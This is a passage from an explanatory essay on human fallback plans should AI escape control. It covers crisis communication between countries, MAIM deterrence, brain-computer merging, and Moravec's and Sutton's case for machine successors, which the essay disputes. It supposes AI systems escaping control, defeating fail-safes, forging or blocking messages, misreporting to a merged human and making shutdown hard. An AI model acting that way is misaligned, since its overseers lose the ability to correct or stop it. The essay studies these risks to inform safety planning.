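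Governments also have to prevent other countries from mistaking their emergency measures for an attack. If one country suddenly disconnected its undersea cables, its neighbors might suspect that it was preparing for war. The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar danger with nuclear weapons, and in 1971 they agreed to notify each other immediately of any accident that might set one off. They also agreed to announce in advance any missile launch that would go beyond their own territory toward the other country. An agreement on AI could likewise require countries to announce large shutdowns and to say when they had lost control of a system. They would need to send these messages in a way that an AI could not forge or block, such as by courier or over a dedicated line with codes exchanged in person.

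Countries would be less willing to admit an accident if they expected rivals to exploit it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, propose a deterrence system called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states sabotage any rival that makes a dangerous bid for AI dominance. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* objects that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other country without nuclear weapons. It adds that there is no obvious threshold for attacking, and that spies could hardly learn enough about a rival's progress to justify a war. MAIM would also make a real loss of control harder to recognize. If China had threatened to sabotage American data centers and an AI then disabled several, American officials would suspect China.

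Governments have stated intentions and held exercises more often than they have published plans. According to Jackson, the US AI Action Plan of 2025 calls for a stronger federal capacity to respond to AI incidents, and China's AI+ policy of the same year calls for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France in which 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a simulated AI crisis. A Canadian research center held a similar exercise with the Canadian government in 2025. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* urges governments to start preparing for the hardest scenarios immediately.

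The leading AI companies have published safety frameworks, but these mostly cover the tests and safeguards a model needs before release. OpenAI's 30-minute rule for pausing agents after severe alerts is closer to a crisis plan, though it covers only one company.

A rogue AI could read a published plan and learn which cables people will cut first, but a secret plan is hard to coordinate among dozens of countries and companies. The best compromise may be to publish who calls whom and keep the technical steps offline. Even a good plan comes too late if the AI has already spread around the world, and people would then have to live without the machines.

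### Joining the machines

Kaku proposes that humans merge with robots once robots can evade his kill chip. In the February 2018 Reddit answer quoted by Rivers, he placed the merger centuries from now and left it to the people of the far future, "not us", to decide how far to modify themselves. But in Curiosity Daily's *Michio Kaku on Interstellar Travel, Artificial Intelligence, and Immortality*, he expected robots to be able to remove the chip in the 22nd century.

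Kaku imagines that people who merge with robots would look much as they do now, because they would still want others to admire them. They could also download their minds into mechanical bodies and explore other planets. Kaku accepts that whether such a copy is really you depends on how you define yourself. If it is only a copy, the original person stays behind with the robots and is no safer than before.

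The timing of his proposed merger is also a problem, because once robots can defeat every fail-safe, people can no longer insist on a merger and the robots may see no benefit in one. People would have to join the machines earlier, while they could still set the terms.

Elon Musk wants to start much sooner. His company Neuralink makes brain implants, and in Axios' *Elon Musk* he says he wants a "symbiosis" with AI to spread intelligence widely, so that governments and large corporations don't have a monopoly on it in purely digital form. Otherwise, he thinks, humans could end up like monkeys and apes confined to small habitats and zoos. In a 2017 tweet quoted by Fortune (2017), he said his aim was "to avoid AI becoming other." In a 2020 presentation, according to CleanTechnica's *Our Future Will Be Controlled By “Combined Will Of The People* (2020), he said the implants would leave the world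 under the control of "the combined will of the people of Earth."

Today's implants are far from this. Current Affairs' *Don’t Let Elon Musk Implant a Device in Your Skull* reports that 12 people had received one by September of the previous year, in a trial meant to let paralyzed people operate phones and computers by thought. This is valuable for the patients, but controlling a computer does not make them part of a superior mind. The article also argues that Musk can't be trusted with the technology. If one company sold everyone's link to AI, it would have the kind of monopoly the implants are meant to prevent.

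#### Who would make the decisions

Musk wants implants to speed up communication between humans and AI. His main technical argument is that people communicate at a few bits per second and AI can do so at terabits per second, so talking to humans would be "like talking to a tree" for an AI (Fortune, 2024).

A faster connection between brain and computer helps only if the connection is what slows people down. The neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister estimated in 2024 that people think and act at only about 10 bits per second, whether typing or playing video games. They argue that the limit lies in the brain and that an implant would not raise it. At that rate, a machine working at one terabit per second would process 100 billion times as much information as its human partner.

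If the human part can consider one decision a second and the machine part makes 1,000, the human can check only one in a thousand, and a smaller share as the machine gets faster. The machine would have to make the other decisions alone or wait for the human. If it waited, the pair would lose its advantage over machines without a human attached.

People can still control things that are faster than they are. A factory owner decides what the factory makes and whether it stays open, but doesn't approve every movement on the production line. The human half of a merged mind might similarly choose the goals and leave the details to the machine. Musk seems to have something like this in mind. According to Inverse, he pictures the brain as a limbic system that supplies impulses and a cortex that tries to control them, with AI as a third layer that is far more intelligent than the cortex but coexists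 peacefully with both.

The comparison gives some support to his hope, because hunger has no intelligence and still gets people to plan meals and run farms. But the cortex can also overrule hunger, as it does when people diet, and drugs can now suppress it. A much cleverer third layer might find ways to change what the human part wanted. It would also choose which few decisions to show the person and how to describe them. The human would remain in charge only if the machine part reported honestly and accepted correction, the same corrigibility an ordinary robot needs. Merging doesn't solve that problem, and if people could solve it, they would have much less reason to merge.

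Merging with a machine also makes the machine harder to switch off. If half of someone's memory and judgment ran on an AI system, shutting it down could injure or kill them. If millions of people depended on such systems, a government would hardly dare to order a shutdown. People who refused an implant would be no safer than before and might have to compete with neighbors who had accepted one.

### Accepting the machines as successors

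Moravec expected robots to outcompete people but did not consider this a defeat. In *Robot* (1999) he called the machines "mind children", built in our image, and wrote that we should give them every advantage and bow out when we can no longer contribute. Parents don't normally consider their lives failures because their children outlive and surpass them. Moravec thought that a person's pattern of thoughts matters, not the body that carries it, so a machine could inherit what is most valuable in humanity.

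Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on machines that learn from rewards, thinks succession is inevitable. He gave four reasons in a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel: humanity has no common government or agreed view of how to run the world, researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works, they will not stop at the human level, and the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. Sutton considers the change a major step in the history of the universe, from beings that reproduce to beings that people and machines design. He thinks people can choose whether to see the new minds as offspring and be proud of them, or as strangers and be horrified.

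Business Insider's *If you can't beat 'em, join 'em* quotes Musk's similar suggestion to "think of humanity as a biological boot loader for digital superintelligence." A boot loader is a small program that starts a computer's main software and then has nothing more to do. Fortune (2025) reports that the investor Peter Thiel struggled to answer when asked whether he would prefer the human race to endure.

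Sutton's four reasons closely resemble the argument of people who fear a takeover, and the same objections apply. People do sometimes limit a technology without a world government, and intelligence doesn't always win power, since many intelligent people work for less intelligent bosses. Even if succession is inevitable, it isn't necessarily good, and we may still be able to influence when it happens and what the successors are like.

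A few engineers who built a successor would be choosing for eight billion people. Nobody has asked the people who would be replaced, and most Americans in Quinnipiac's September 2026 poll wanted AI companies at least to slow down. Sutton's supporters could reply that no generation votes on whether the next one will take over, but children don't need their parents to die in order to grow up, and the parents in one family don't decide for all the others.

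The comparison with children also fails if the machines feel nothing. Bostrom has compared a future full of technological marvels, but with no one to enjoy them, to a Disneyland without children. Nobody knows how to test whether a machine has experiences. Competition would not select for machines with feelings either, if feelings gave them no advantage in trading or fighting.

The successors might also have experiences but no values worth passing on. Moravec's machines carry on human culture, but a machine could learn everything people ever wrote, care about none of it, and use the galaxy to make paperclips.

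Even someone who cares only about the successors has a strong reason to wait. If the successors could spend the next billion years exploring the universe, delaying them by a century to find out whether they have feelings and decent values would use up one ten-millionth of that time. Releasing the wrong successors could waste all of it. This argument holds unless people are likely to destroy themselves during the delay or can't prevent someone else from releasing successors first.

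### Lives, control and legacy

The four plans protect different things, and each does so only under certain conditions.

| Plan | Human lives | Human control | Something that continues after us |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live without the machines | Protected if the machines leave people alone | Kept over whatever people can run themselves | Ordinary descendants |
| Agree on a crisis plan | Protected if people act before the AI spreads | Restored if the plan works | Ordinary descendants |
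| Join the machines | Protected for those who join, if the machine part allows it | Doubtful once the machine part is much faster | Partly human minds |
| Accept successors | Not protected | Given up | Machines, whose existence may or may not be worth anything |

The first two plans work well together, and people can abandon them at little cost if the danger turns out to be imaginary. They would lose some money on spare generators and training, but the generators would still be useful during power outages caused by storms.

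Joining the machines or handing control to them could be irreversible. Someone who thinks humans deserve no special protection may accept that, but most people who want a fallback plan want one that keeps them alive.

Even people who oppose replacement have a reason to care about the machines' values, because if every attempt to stop the machines fails, those values will determine how they treat the remaining humans. Developers who give an AI system some concern for people are therefore also preparing for that case, although it would be better if it never happened.
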